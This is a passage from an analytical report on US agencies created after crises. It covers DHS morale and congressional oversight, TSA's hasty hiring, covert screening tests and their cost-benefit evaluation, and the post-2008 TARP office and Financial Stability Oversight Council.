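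The department's offices were scattered around Washington, and it planned to bring many of them together in a shared headquarters on the grounds of St. Elizabeths, a historic psychiatric hospital. In *Federal Real Property* (2014), GAO reported that the estimated cost had grown from $3.3 billion to $4.5 billion and that the completion date had slipped from 2015 to 2026. Officials attributed both changes to Congress, which had provided over $1.6 billion less than they requested. The Coast Guard moved to the site in 2013, and the secretary's office followed in 2019.

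### Morale

Employees were unhappy from the department's early years. The department came last of 36 agencies for job satisfaction in the government's 2006 staff survey. The best-known measure since then is Best Places to Work in the Federal Government, a ranking by the nonprofit Partnership for Public Service. The department placed 29th of 30 large agencies in 2007 and 31st of 33 in 2011.

The ranking combines employees' answers to three questions into a score out of 100. FedAgent's *DOJ, DHS Near Bottom of Best Places to Work Rankings* explains that employees say whether they would recommend their organization as a place to work, and how satisfied they are with their job and with the organization. Until 2024 the answers came from the Federal Employee Viewpoint Survey, which the Office of Personnel Management ran.

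Security Magazine's *DHS Ranks Last in Job Satisfaction Among Large Federal Agencies* (2013) reported that the department's score had fallen more than six points in a year. In 2014 the score fell again, to what the magazine called its lowest since the department's founding. The department still ranked last in 2019, according to a GAO report on its morale, but by 2023 it was the most improved large agency, according to FedAgent's *How Federal Law Enforcement Agencies Ranked in the Best Places to Work*. The Partnership for Public Service's *2024 Best Places to Work in the Federal Government Rankings* (2025) gives the 2024 figures.

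| Year | Score | Rank among large agencies |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | about 53 | last of 19 |
| 2013 | 46.8 | last of 19 |
| 2014 | 44 | last |
| 2019 | – | last |
| 2023 | about 6 points above 2022 | 14th of 17 |
| 2024 | 65.1 | 14th of 18 |
| 2025 (different survey) | 26.1 | not comparable |

The department has improved more than its ranks show. Its score rose by 21 points between 2014 and 2024. A rise in the government-wide score, from about 57 to 67.7, accounts for roughly half of that gain, but the department still narrowed its gap with the government average from about 13 points to fewer than 3.

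HSToday's *DHS Named Most Improved Large Agency in Annual Best Places to Work* reports that Alejandro Mayorkas, then the secretary, credited three years of listening to employees and acting on what they said for the improvement. He stood to benefit from that explanation, and a 2023 pay rise for airport screeners may also have helped.

The fall to 26.1 in 2025 is much harder to interpret. The Office of Personnel Management canceled its survey that August, so the Partnership for Public Service ran its own in November and December. The 2024 scores had drawn on more than a million federal employees, but the new survey had only 11,083 respondents. About 1,100 of them worked for the department, which had more than 260,000 employees. The Partnership did not have the government's list of employees, and it warned that the results were not directly comparable with earlier ones. Unhappy employees may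 have been more likely to answer.

Morale probably did fall, since the score for the whole government was only 32 and 58 percent of respondents said their engagement had worsened since late 2024. But most of the department's drop reflects some mixture of a government-wide decline and the change of method, because its gap with the government average grew by only about three points, to six. Its employees were slightly more likely than others to say that political leaders motivated them (8.9 percent against 7.5 percent).

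Future comparisons will be even harder. Wagner (2026) reports in *OPM formally ends FEVS in favor of agency-specific surveys* that the Office of Personnel Management formally replaced the government-wide survey with separate ones for each agency in November 2026.

### The merger or the work?

If the merger itself made people unhappy, morale should be low throughout the department. The Partnership for Public Service published separate scores for the components in 2024, and they differ widely:

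| Component | 2024 score |
|---|---|
| Citizenship and Immigration Services | 77.8 |
| Coast Guard | 75.9 |
| FEMA | 74.7 |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency | 71.7 |
| Secret Service | 66.2 |
| Immigration and Customs Enforcement | 62.7 |
| Transportation Security Administration | 60.7 |
| Customs and Border Protection | 60.3 |

Four of these components scored above the government average of 67.7, including FEMA, which had suffered badly in the merger. Congress abolished the Immigration and Naturalization Service in the merger and divided its work among Citizenship and Immigration Services, ICE and Customs and Border Protection. All three went through the same upheaval, but Citizenship and Immigration Services, which processes applications, scored at least 15 points higher than the other two, which police the border and arrest people.

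The nature of the work therefore seems to affect morale more than the merger does, at least today. Scores from agencies that Congress left out of the merger only partly support this. The FBI scored 63.8 and the Bureau of Prisons 41.0, but the Drug Enforcement Administration scored 77.6, so law enforcement work does not always mean low morale.

The merger may have mattered more in the early years. In its 2012 report on the department's morale, GAO found job satisfaction 4.5 percentage points lower than in the rest of the government. In most pay categories, the department's employees were less satisfied than those in the same category elsewhere in the government, so low pay did not explain the whole gap. But GAO found that ICE and the Transportation Security Administration accounted for a large part of the gap, while some components scored above average. Both findings are compatible with a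 department-wide problem that was worst in a few kinds of work.

Leadership, pay and conditions across the government are more likely causes of the recovery after 2014 than the merger or the work, because the department kept its basic structure and main tasks. They are also easier to change than a department's structure.

### Oversight by a hundred committees

Congress merged 22 agencies but not the committees that supervised them. In its 2004 report, the 9/11 Commission found that the department's leaders answered to 88 committees and subcommittees. One expert had told the commission that this was perhaps the largest obstacle to the department's development. The commission recommended that each chamber choose a single permanent committee to oversee the department.

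Later counts were higher. NPR put the number at 108 in 2010. Thomas Kean and Lee Hamilton, who had led the commission, wrote in *Homeland Confusion* (2013) that more than 100 committees and subcommittees claimed jurisdiction. The Department of Defense, with a budget about ten times as large, answered to 36. Totals vary partly because some include caucuses and other informal groups, which cannot send legislation to the full chamber.

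Both chambers gave homeland security a permanent committee, as the commission had advised, but left much of the department's oversight to other committees. In October 2004 the Senate added homeland security to the title of its Governmental Affairs Committee, but did not give it authority over the Coast Guard, the Transportation Security Administration, the Secret Service or most immigration work. The House made its temporary homeland security committee permanent in January 2005, but other committees kept much of their power over the Coast Guard, FEMA and immigration. Committee leaders had little reason to give up oversight of agencies that mattered to their voters and donors, and the benefits of a simpler system would have gone mostly to the department.

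Spending was an exception, because in 2003 the appropriations committees, which set agencies' yearly budgets, each created one subcommittee for homeland security. They could do this by rearranging their own subcommittees, without taking power from another committee. Oversight is therefore most fragmented among the committees that write other laws and hold hearings.

Congressional oversight creates a lot of work for the Department of Homeland Security. In 2009, according to NPR, the department sent 232 witnesses to 166 hearings, answered 11,680 letters and gave 2,058 briefings, or about eight every working day. The department estimated that this took 66 work-years and cost about $10 million. That is a tiny share of its staff time and money, but much of the burden falls on a few senior officials, whose time is scarce.

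The evidence that divided oversight did harm beyond the workload it created is weaker. Kean and Hamilton argued that it had left the country vulnerable to small boats and aircraft, cyberattacks and biological weapons. These threats would be difficult to counter under any committee system, so their persistence does not show that the committees were at fault.

The legislative record is more persuasive. Congress passes a defense authorization act every year, which lets it review the military's programs together. The House did not pass a comprehensive authorization bill for homeland security until July 2017, after eight committee chairs had agreed in writing on how to work together, and the Senate never voted on it. Congress did pass some reforms despite divided jurisdiction, rebuilding FEMA's powers in 2006 and creating the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency in 2018.

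Fragmented oversight may do more harm to Congress than to the department. Joshua Clinton, David Lewis and Jennifer Selin surveyed federal executives for *Influencing the Bureaucracy* (2014) and found that Congress had less influence over an agency, relative to the White House, when more committees oversaw it. The finding rests on executives' own judgments and does not prove that extra committees cause the loss of influence. But it suggests that members who defended their committees' jurisdiction in 2004 may have weakened Congress as a whole, which would help the president gain the control that Cohen and colleagues describe.

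Keeping the old committees also has some merit. A committee that has long dealt with fisheries or floods is likely to notice when the department neglects them. A single homeland security committee might have focused mostly on terrorism in 2005 and mostly on immigration in 2026, which could have worsened mission displacement.

A simpler committee structure does not guarantee agreement either. Each chamber has a single homeland security subcommittee for appropriations, yet the department's funding lapsed three times between October 2025 and April 2026, for a total of about four months, by the dates in GAO's assessment. The longest lapse, from February 14 to April 30, occurred during a dispute in Congress over the department's immigration operations in Minnesota and elsewhere.

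## The Transportation Security Administration and airport screening

President Bush signed the act that created the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) on November 19, 2001. Undercover inspectors can test much of the agency's work directly, unlike that of most agencies created after crises.

Before the act, airlines hired private companies to screen passengers. Government Executive's *Security Sweep* reports that staff turnover at those companies was 105 percent a year, probably because of low pay and poor training. In 1996 Congress authorized the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to certify screening companies and set standards for them, but the FAA never issued the final rules, according to GAO's Dillingham in *Aviation Security* (2002).

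### Hiring a workforce in a year

The act gave TSA one year to put federal passenger screeners in 429 airports, and until December 31, 2002 to screen every checked bag for explosives. TSA started with 12 employees and borrowed executives from companies and other agencies, according to the DHS Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Transportation Security Administration's Management Controls* (2005). Eight months later, by July 13, 2002, it had hired only 2,475 of an estimated 33,000 passenger screeners. Dillingham reported that it would have to hire 7,600 a month, rather than the roughly 5,000 it had planned.

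TSA still met the November deadline at all 429 airports, and by the end of the year it had hired 56,267 passenger and baggage screeners. Government Executive gives a figure of about 61,000, which counts everyone who accepted a job offer. The Homeland Security Act extended the baggage deadline for some airports, giving them up to another year to install the machines.

Congress had freed TSA from the usual federal hiring rules, and TSA's leaders refused to consider missing the deadline. Specialists wrote the job descriptions and entrance tests in one month, work that one of the psychologists involved said normally takes the public sector six. Some shortcuts caused trouble. Clerks had to retype attendance records, for example, and about 2 percent of screeners received late or incorrect pay.

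The new workforce was more stable than the old one. Turnover was 10 percent in the first months, and TSA expected it to settle at about 25 percent a year. Hiring standards were also higher, since only 15 percent of the old contract screeners passed TSA's entrance tests. But neither turnover nor the pass rate measures whether the new screeners found more weapons.

### The NCS Pearson contract

TSA did not have time to build its own recruitment office. In February 2002 it hired NCS Pearson, a company that tested and recruited staff for businesses and government agencies. Pearson proposed to find 30,000 screeners in 32 weeks, using its existing offices, for $104 million. TSA did not yet know how many screeners it needed, so it could not negotiate a fixed price. It signed a contract that paid for hours worked up to a ceiling, so the government bore most of the risk of rising costs.

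| Date | Contract ceiling |
|---|---|
| February 25, 2002 | $103 million |
| September 6, 2002 | $154 million |
| September 30, 2002 | $344 million |
| November 4, 2002 | $660 million |
| April 1, 2003 | $741 million |

The ceiling therefore rose more than sixfold in under nine months and reached its final level after 13. The DHS Office of Inspector General identified several changes that raised the cost:

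- Within a month of signing, TSA told Pearson to replace its existing offices with temporary assessment centers, each within two hours' drive of the airports it served. Pearson opened about 150, many in hotels. TSA never analyzed what this would cost.
- TSA raised its staffing requirement to about 58,000 and asked for a reserve of approved applicants. Pearson had to qualify 129,000 people in all.
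- TSA did not give Pearson a schedule of airports until June 14, which left about 13 weeks for most of the work.
- Far more applicants failed than Pearson had expected. It had planned to assess 35,000 people and ended up assessing about 328,000.

Newspapers concentrated on the hotels where Pearson assessed applicants, such as a resort in Telluride, Colorado, where TSA hired 51 screeners at a cost of nearly $40,000 each. In Topeka, Kansas, it hired four, at more than $143,000 each. But large centers added much more to the total cost. The New York center produced 4,093 screeners at about $14,500 each.

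The number of applicants explains more of the cost increase than the resorts do. Pearson's original price of $104 million was for a much smaller job, and works out at about $3,000 for each person it expected to assess. The final $741 million works out at about $2,300 for each person it did assess. The spending may still have been unreasonable, since assessing about nine times as many people should have brought economies of scale.

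The Defense Contract Audit Agency, which checks contractors' bills for the government, questioned $298 million of Pearson's expenses because the supporting documents were inadequate, but it did not find that Pearson had misspent that amount. The records were so poor that the auditors declined to give an opinion on the whole bill. In December 2004 TSA and Pearson settled at the $741 million ceiling, $144 million less than Pearson had billed.

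TSA's supervision was also weak. One contracting officer managed this contract and many other large ones, and program managers told Pearson to keep working after it exceeded its approved funding. TSA made so many decisions orally or by email that the inspector general could not determine who chose the temporary centers. Government Executive's *Management flaws cited for cost hikes on screener hiring contract* quotes both sides. A Pearson spokeswoman said the findings confirmed the company's view that TSA's changes had driven up the cost, while a TSA official blamed a "fluid" environment. TSA's purchasing office later grew from two people to 94.

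Haste added to the cost of the transition. A TSA executive said that with more time, Pearson could have rented hotel space outside the peak season. Nobody has estimated how much a later deadline would have saved, but much of the cost would have remained because TSA would still have needed a larger workforce and tougher tests than it first planned.

### Covert tests since 1978

Covert tests of airport screening are older than TSA. The table shows the main published and leaked results.

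| Tests | Share of threat items missed | Status |
|---|---|---|
| FAA, 1978 | 13% | Official |
| FAA, 1987 | 20% | Official |
| TSA, early 2002, 32 large airports | Almost 25% | Official |
| TSA, 2006, Los Angeles | About 75% | Leaked |
| TSA, 2006, Chicago O'Hare | About 60% | Leaked |
| TSA, 2006, San Francisco | About 20% | Leaked |
| Inspector general, 2015 | 67 of 70 (96%) | Leaked |
| Inspector general, 2017 | Over half, perhaps about 80% | Leaked |

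GAO published the 1978 and 1987 results in a 2000 report and noted that screeners did worse as the FAA made its tests more realistic. Later testers probably hid their items better, so the rising miss rates in the table do not show that screening has deteriorated. The 2002 result, which Dillingham reported, dates from when private contractors still ran most checkpoints. It is the nearest thing to a baseline for the federal workforce, but the test items were guns, dynamite and bombs, which may have been easier to find than the items in later tests.

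The 2006 figures come from a classified TSA report that USA Today obtained in 2007. That November, GAO publicly told Congress that its investigators had carried bomb components through checkpoints at 19 airports, but it gave no failure rate. TSA officials compromised some tests in this period. In 2006, according to Defense Daily, they warned staff around the country about an inspector general's test of access to secure areas and passed on a description of a tester.

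The best-known result is from June 2015, when *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports* (Fishel, Thomas and colleagues, 2015) reported that officials briefed on the inspector general's tests had described 67 failures in 70 attempts. In one, a tester set off a metal detector, but the officer who patted him down missed the fake bomb taped to his back. The inspector general has never published the figure. Roth, who was inspector general at the time, told Congress in September 2015 that the tests took place at eight airports and that his investigators "found layers of security simply missing" (The Washington Times, 2015). In *Frustrated Travelers*, Roth (2016) called the results "troubling and disappointing" and said that the details were secret.

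TSA should have known about the problem before the inspector general found it because, according to Defense Daily's *TSA's Own Covert Testing Showed Failures, DHS IG Says*, its internal tests had already produced similar results. After the leak, the Department of Homeland Security removed TSA's acting head, and TSA drew up 22 major corrective actions. A year later 21 were still open, though Inspector General Roth was satisfied with the response and said that TSA was assessing its failings honestly for the first time in memory.

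The evidence for the 80 percent failure rate in 2017 is much weaker. Kerley and Cook (2017), in *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports*, relied on one unnamed source, who said that screeners, their equipment or their procedures had failed more than half the time. When ABC News suggested 80 percent, the source replied, "You are in the ballpark." Bach (2017), in *TSA Airport Checks Are 'Disturbingly' Bad at Spotting Weapons*, called this an improvement on 2015, but the two sets of tests may have differed in difficulty.

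Two years later, GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019) examined how TSA ran its own tests and what it did with the results. GAO compared tests by airport staff with the same tests by headquarters staff, and concluded that TSA could not be sure the airport results were reliable. In 2015, TSA had also set up a process for fixing the weaknesses its inspectors found. The inspectors submitted nine, and by September 2018 TSA had formally resolved none. In some cases it had taken up to seven months to decide which office was responsible.

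The newest audit, which the inspector general issued in November 2025, shows a worse breakdown. It followed undercover tests that raised doubts about TSA's decision that year to let passengers keep their shoes on. CBS News' *A security warning, buried* reports that the department classified a key finding as Top Secret and allowed only 13 people to see it. None of them led TSA, which would have to fix the problem. Secretary Kristi Noem told Congress that the department had carried out all the recommendations, but in March 2026 the inspector general wrote that he had received no evidence of this.

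### What a failure rate shows

Seventy tests are enough to rule out luck as the main explanation for the 2015 result. If the tests were a random sample, the true miss rate would probably be between 88 and 99 percent. But they were not random, because inspectors choose methods they think will work. Fishel and colleagues recount that John Pistole, then the head of TSA, told Congress in 2013 that the testers were like "super terrorists" because they knew exactly what screeners looked for. Pistole had an interest in excusing the failures, but his point is sound. The 2015 miss rate estimates how often screeners miss items hidden by experts, and most attackers are not experts.

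Covert tests also cannot measure whether screening forces attackers to use less reliable bombs, because a tester's fake bomb does not have to explode. Richard Reid, who tried to blow up an airliner with a bomb in his shoe in December 2001, and Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, who hid one in his underwear in 2009, both got past screeners at European airports, but neither bomb detonated properly. Screening may have helped by forcing them to use small, unreliable devices.

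Even a weak checkpoint can disrupt a plot that involves several people. Suppose four hijackers must each get a weapon through, and screeners catch or miss each one independently. At the 2015 miss rate, all four would succeed about 84 percent of the time. At a miss rate of 80 percent, they would succeed 41 percent of the time, and at 25 percent, less than 1 percent of the time. Improving detection from very poor to poor therefore helps a good deal against a team like the September 11 hijackers, but less against a lone bomber.

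Deterrence is even harder to measure. Would-be attackers do not know the true miss rate, and the visible checkpoint may deter some of them. Others may attack a train or a crowded terminal instead, in which case the checkpoint protects aircraft without making the country much safer. Attacks are too rare for counting them to settle the question.

### Comparing costs and benefits

Mark Stewart, an engineer, and John Mueller, a political scientist, proposed a way to judge security measures despite this uncertainty. They estimate a measure's yearly benefit as:

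**benefit = attack probability × loss from an attack × reduction in risk**

The attack probability is the yearly chance of a successful attack without the measure. The reduction in risk is the share of the risk that the measure removes by deterring, stopping or limiting an attack. A measure is worth having if its benefit exceeds its cost.

*A Risk and Cost-Benefit Assessment of United States Aviation Security Measures* (2008) compares two defenses against hijackers. Hardened cockpit doors cost about $40 million a year and reduced the risk by an estimated 16.7 percent or so. Air marshals, armed officers who travel on some flights, cost about $900 million a year and reduced the risk by an estimated 1.7 percent or so, because they are on few flights and the other defenses would often stop a hijacking anyway. If attacks would otherwise kill 300 people a year, equivalent to a September 11 every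 decade, the doors cost $800,000 for each life saved and the marshals $180 million. American regulators usually accept costs of $1 million to $10 million for each life saved.

The same figures show how much depends on the attack probability. Suppose that an attack would cause $50 billion in losses:

| Yearly chance of an attack | Benefit of doors (cost $40 million) | Benefit of marshals (cost $900 million) |
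|---|---|---|
| 1 in 500 | $17 million | $1.7 million |
| 1 in 100 | $83 million | $8.3 million |
| 1 in 10 | $833 million | $83 million |
| Certain | $8.3 billion | $833 million |

The doors pay for themselves if the yearly chance of an attack is above about 1 in 210, but the marshals would not, even if an attack were certain every year. If the loss from an attack were $200 billion, the marshals would break even at a yearly chance of 27 percent, or roughly one attack every four years.

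The reductions in risk are Stewart and Mueller's judgments, and a defender of air marshals could dispute them. But if the yearly chance of an attack is 1 in 10 and the loss would be $50 billion, marshals would have to remove 18 percent of the risk to justify their cost, about eleven times the estimate. The case for cockpit doors is stronger, but the doors also create a risk. In 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot locked the captain out of the cockpit, then crashed the plane and killed all 150 people on board.

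The stronger doors, which look like the best value of the measures, did not require a new agency such as TSA. Airlines installed them under rules from the FAA, the existing regulator.

### Travelers who drove instead

Airport security also takes passengers time, so some drive instead, which is more dangerous than flying. The economists Garrick Blalock, Vrinda Kadiyali and Daniel Simon studied this in *The Impact of Post-9/11 Airport Security Measures on the Demand for Air Travel* (2007). Airports had introduced the new checks at different times, so they could compare passenger numbers at airports that already had them with numbers at airports that did not. This helped separate the effect of security from the effect of people's fear of flying after the attacks.

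"The Impact of Post-9/11 Airport Security Measures on the Demand for Air Travel" found that screening checked bags reduced passenger numbers by about 6 percent overall, and by about 9 percent on flights from the 50 busiest airports. It found that replacing private passenger screeners with federal ones had little effect. It also estimates that travelers driving instead of flying led to roughly 130 additional road deaths in the last three months of 2002.

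The number of deaths is less certain than the fall in passengers, because it depends on how many people drove instead of staying at home. The effect may also have faded as airports became faster at checking bags. But if it had continued at the same rate for a year, it would have caused about 520 deaths, more than the 300 yearly deaths from attacks that Stewart and Mueller assumed. Slow screening can therefore cause road deaths, which an agency will miss if it counts only the threats it stops.

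In a separate study published in 2009, the same economists attributed 327 road deaths a month in late 2001 to travelers' response to the attacks. Most of that response came before TSA had changed much at airports, so those deaths should not be attributed to its screening.

### Staffing, technology and funding

TSA has tried to shorten lines by giving some passengers lighter checks. Its PreCheck program was meant for travelers it had already vetted, but from 2012 TSA also let in many others without assessing them individually. Expecting to need fewer screeners, it asked to cut 1,441 full-time screener positions in its 2015 budget and 1,666 in the next. TSA dropped several of the shortcuts after the inspector general called some of them an unacceptable risk. He blamed the long lines of 2016 on these decisions, which had left TSA with fewer screeners for a record number of passengers.

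Buying machines has not reliably solved the problem either. By 2013 TSA had spent about $150 million on body scanners, but most passengers still walked through metal detectors because the agency had no overall plan for using the scanners. In 2014 the inspector general reviewed checked-bag screening and found no noticeable improvement since 2009, despite $540 million spent on equipment and $11 million on training. In August 2026 TSA announced Horizon 25, a strategy to modernize checkpoints and buy new technology faster. Its past purchases suggest that buying faster will not help much unless it plans how to use the equipment.

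When the department's funding lapsed in 2025 and 2026, screeners had to keep working without pay. CBS News reported that by late March 2026, 40 days into the longest lapse, more than 450 officers had left and over a tenth of front-line screeners were missing work. The officers who left were only about 1 percent of the workforce, so the absences probably did more to lengthen lines. Federal employment had given screeners better pay and training than the old contractors offered, but it also exposed airports to disputes in Congress unrelated to aviation.

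### Private screeners and the 2026 proposals

The 2001 act kept private screeners at five airports as a trial, and since 2004 other airports have been able to apply to use them through the Screening Partnership Program. The program now covers 20 airports, including San Francisco and Kansas City, according to CBS News' *Tampa, Charleston and Des Moines airports join new TSA privatized security initiative*. Unlike the companies that airlines hired before 2001, these contractors follow TSA's procedures under federal supervision and must by law match federal pay and benefits.

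The most striking evidence for private screening is the leaked 2006 result from San Francisco, where contractors missed about 20 percent of test items, while federal screeners missed 75 percent in Los Angeles and 60 percent in Chicago. But three airports are too few for a general conclusion. The inspector general also found that TSA and contractor staff in San Francisco tipped off screeners about covert tests in 2003 and 2004. This makes the airport a poor model, though it does not show that anyone cheated in 2006.

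Broader comparisons show little difference between private and federal screeners. In 2012 GAO found that private screeners did slightly better than average at some airports and slightly worse at others, but it could not attribute the differences to who employed them. TSA once estimated that private screening cost 17 percent more than its own, then reduced the figure to 3 percent in 2011 after GAO criticized its method. Pay, training and entry standards have improved since 2001, probably more because of federal rules than because screeners became federal employees.

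A contractor may have an advantage during a funding lapse because it can keep paying its staff if the government has already committed the money. Interest in private screening grew in 2026. The administration's 2027 budget proposal would give private firms more of the work (Skores and Luhby, 2026, *TSA security to be privatized at Tampa International Airport*). In May, TSA introduced Gold+, which would have let contractors run broader security operations and supply specialized technology under federal oversight. At a Senate hearing in July, President Trump's nominee to lead TSA defended the existing private program as good for workers (Yamat, 2026, *Trump's pick to lead TSA calls private airport screening program 'pro-worker'*).

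The main screeners' union, which represents about 47,000 officers, said Gold+ would weaken security and threaten its members' jobs. In August it sued TSA for records of how the agency developed the plan. Tampa and Charleston had opted in, but Tampa decided on August 24 to keep its federal screeners after studying the details, according to Lyden and Newborn (2026), in *Tampa International Airport reverses course, decides not to privatize security screening*. TSA abandoned Gold+ within hours, before any airport had switched. Vasile (2026), in *TSA Scraps 'Gold+'*, reports that TSA promised an "evolved" version of the Screening Partnership Program instead, without explaining what would change.

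## Financial bodies created after the 2008 crisis

In October 2008, during the financial crisis, the US Treasury opened an emergency office to run the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP), the $700 billion bank rescue. The Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010 created three permanent bodies. The Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) watches for threats to the financial system, the Office of Financial Research (OFR) supplies it with data, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) polices how lenders treat their customers. The TARP office had only days to prepare, but it came closer to doing its main job than FSOC or the OFR did.

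### The Treasury's rescue office

In 2008 the Treasury had a plan ready to buy mortgage-related securities from banks. Congress passed the rescue law on October 3, and the Treasury opened its Office of Financial Stability three days later. On October 14 the Treasury changed course and announced that it would spend $250 billion on shares in banks.

Government money strengthens a bank more when it buys new shares in the bank than when it buys securities the bank holds. Suppose a bank's assets exceed its debts by $5 billion, a cushion that absorbs losses. If the government buys $10 billion of the bank's securities for what they are worth, the bank has more cash but the same cushion. If the government pays $10 billion for securities worth $8 billion, the cushion grows by $2 billion. If it buys $10 billion of new shares, the cushion grows by $10 billion. Buying shares also spared the Treasury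 from pricing thousands of complicated securities during a panic.

The Treasury could switch from a plan that no longer fitted the problem because Congress had let it buy any financial instrument it considered necessary to stabilize markets, after consulting the chairman of the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the central bank. Posner and Vermeule argue that legislators in such a crisis have little choice but to hand over broad powers, because they know too little to write detailed instructions. The broad wording also had a drawback. In December 2008 the Treasury used the same money to lend to carmakers, days after a bill to help them had failed in the Senate.

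The office began with almost no staff. According to GAO's *Troubled Asset Relief Program* (2008), it had about 48 people by November 21, many on loan, and had filled five permanent posts. Its managers thought they needed about 130. Yet by November 25 it had put more than $150 billion into 52 institutions. It could move this fast partly because existing bank regulators reviewed the applications.

The Treasury also hired contractors quickly. On October 6 it asked for bids to hold and manage its assets, with a deadline two days later, and it chose a custodian bank on October 14. Most of the early contracts paid for hours worked, like TSA's contract with NCS Pearson, but they were far smaller. GAO was more worried that the Treasury had no way to check whether banks used the money as intended or obeyed the limits on executive pay and dividends.

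Some of these problems lasted. Government Executive's *TARP staffing continues to increase* (2009) reported that the office still had no long-term workforce plan in March 2009. After a year it had close to 200 staff and 52 contractors and financial agents, but no permanent chief investment officer, according to POGO's *GAO Gives Treasury Its One Year TARP Checkup*. The office also had unusually close supervision. Congress had set up a special inspector general and an oversight panel, and GAO had to report at least every 60 days. By January 2011 GAO had made more than 60 recommendations, according to its *Troubled Asset Relief Program* (2011). GAO's *Financial Audit* (2023) records that the office passed an audit of both its accounts and its internal controls for fiscal year 2023. The Department of Homeland Security has never passed the audit of its controls, though its finances are much more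 complicated.

TARP paid out about $443 billion and ended up costing taxpayers about $31 billion, or 7 percent of that. The Treasury made a profit on the banks and lost money on the carmakers, the insurer AIG and mortgage relief, which it never expected to get back. In February 2009 the oversight panel, led by the Harvard law professor Elizabeth Warren, estimated that the Treasury had paid $254 billion for assets worth about $176 billion. The risk paid off, but private investors would have demanded much more for taking it, so the low final cost does not mean that the terms were good. Banks could repay partly because the Fed and other agencies were supporting them too.

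That other support also makes TARP's effect hard to isolate, as GAO warned in its first report. The Center for Public Integrity's *TARP helped stabilize financial institutions but future success questioned* reports that GAO later found the program had some success in stabilizing the financial system, while foreclosures remained a problem. The Treasury had hoped that its main mortgage program would help 3 to 4 million homeowners, but fewer than 2 million got a permanent change to their loans. A small, hurried office was better suited to sending money to a few hundred banks than to helping homeowners, which required millions of separate decisions that the office depended on mortgage companies to make.

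### The council and its four designations

AIG was an insurer, but it had also sold guarantees on mortgage securities and could not honor those guarantees. No regulator had a clear view of the danger. Congress saw this gap in the old system and made the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) responsible for finding such threats.

The council's ten voting members are the Treasury secretary, who chairs it, the heads of eight federal regulators and an independent insurance expert. It can designate a "nonbank", a financial company such as an insurer, as systemically important if its distress or activities could threaten the country's financial stability. Designation requires a two-thirds vote, including the chair's vote. The Fed then supervises the company and sets stricter standards for it.

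FSOC took almost two years, until April 2012, to issue its procedures. Business groups warned that it might face lawsuits if it designated companies before the Fed had defined which ones counted as financial. Insurance Journal (2013) reported that the Fed finished that definition in April 2013. The first designations followed in July.

| Company | Designated | Designation ended | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
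| AIG | July 2013 | September 2017 | Council vote |
| GE Capital | July 2013 | June 2016 | Council vote, after the company shrank |
| Prudential Financial | September 2013 | October 2018 | Council vote |
| MetLife | December 2014 | March 2016 | Court ruling |

GE Capital is the best evidence that designation can work. Its parent company, General Electric, sold most of the business and then asked the council to lift the designation from what was left. General Electric had other reasons to leave finance, but the chance to escape Fed supervision added to them. The council also designated eight clearing houses and payment systems in 2012, under a separate power that has caused much less conflict.

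### The MetLife ruling and the changes of guidance

MetLife sued, and in March 2016 a federal district judge, Rosemary Collyer, struck down its designation. FSOC had said in its guidance that it would assess how vulnerable a company was to financial distress. With MetLife, it had assumed the distress and asked what damage would follow, without admitting that it had changed its approach. Collyer also ruled that FSOC should have considered what designation would cost the company. The Obama administration appealed, and the Trump administration dropped the appeal in 2018.

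Expecting an agency to follow its own guidance is reasonable, but the demand to weigh costs is harder to meet, because nobody can estimate the chance that a particular giant company will fail. Suppose its failure would cost the economy $500 billion, and designation would halve the chance of failure at a cost of $1 billion a year. Designation is worthwhile if the yearly chance of failure is above 1 in 250. No method can reliably tell a chance of 1 in 150 from one of 1 in 400, so a company with good lawyers can always dispute the estimate.

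Guidance issued in 2019 went further than the ruling. Under it, FSOC was to deal with risky activities across an industry first, and to designate a company only as a last resort, after a cost-benefit analysis and an estimate of how likely the company was to get into trouble. In November 2023, under President Biden, the council voted unanimously to remove these requirements, as JD Supra reported. In March 2026 it voted, again unanimously, to propose bringing most of them back, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2026). The Fed's chairman, Jerome Powell, was on the council for both votes, and CREFC's *FSOC Proposes Changes to Nonbank "Systemically Important" Designation*, a summary for the real estate finance industry, quotes him as "very happy" to vote for the 2026 proposal.

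The swings in guidance have made little practical difference. FSOC designated no new company after 2014 under any version. CIGFO's *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council's Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026), written by inspectors general who oversee the member agencies, found that the council's designations committee did not meet between December 2019 and July 2024, although its charter required quarterly meetings. FSOC explained that no company was under consideration and that other committees were monitoring risks. The inspectors general accepted this and suggested changing the charter. At its meeting on September 29, 2026, the council voted only on its minutes and a $9.3 million budget, according to *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026).

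### Why a council of regulators acts slowly

Dodd-Frank abolished only one federal bank regulator, the Office of Thrift Supervision. The others kept their own laws, budgets and staff. Even the two agencies that oversee securities and derivatives stayed separate, partly because different congressional committees supervise them and neither committee wanted to lose its agency. FSOC therefore resembles the arrangement Perrow preferred to the Department of Homeland Security, in which existing agencies coordinate without merging. It avoided the disruption of a merger, but its chair cannot give orders to other members.

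Many investors treat money market funds almost like bank accounts. In September 2008 they rushed to withdraw their money, and the Treasury had to guarantee the funds. In August 2012 the head of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) gave up on stricter rules because three of the five commissioners opposed her. That November, the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) proposed to recommend reforms, which would have obliged the SEC to adopt them or explain in writing why not. The SEC passed its own, milder rules in 2014. Investors rushed to withdraw again in March 2020, and the Fed had to support the funds.

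FSOC's pressure probably helped to revive the reform. But the rules took almost six years, though the weakness they addressed was already obvious in 2008, and they did not prevent another run. Each regulator also has reasons to hold back. If it asks the council to overrule another regulator, it invites the same treatment later, and an agency that gives up authority gets no credit if doing so prevents a crisis.

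### The bank failures of March 2023

Silicon Valley Bank tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 and put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds. When interest rates rose, the bonds lost value. On March 9, 2023, depositors withdrew $42 billion, and the bank failed the next morning. Signature Bank followed two days later and First Republic on May 1. Together the three held more than $500 billion in assets.

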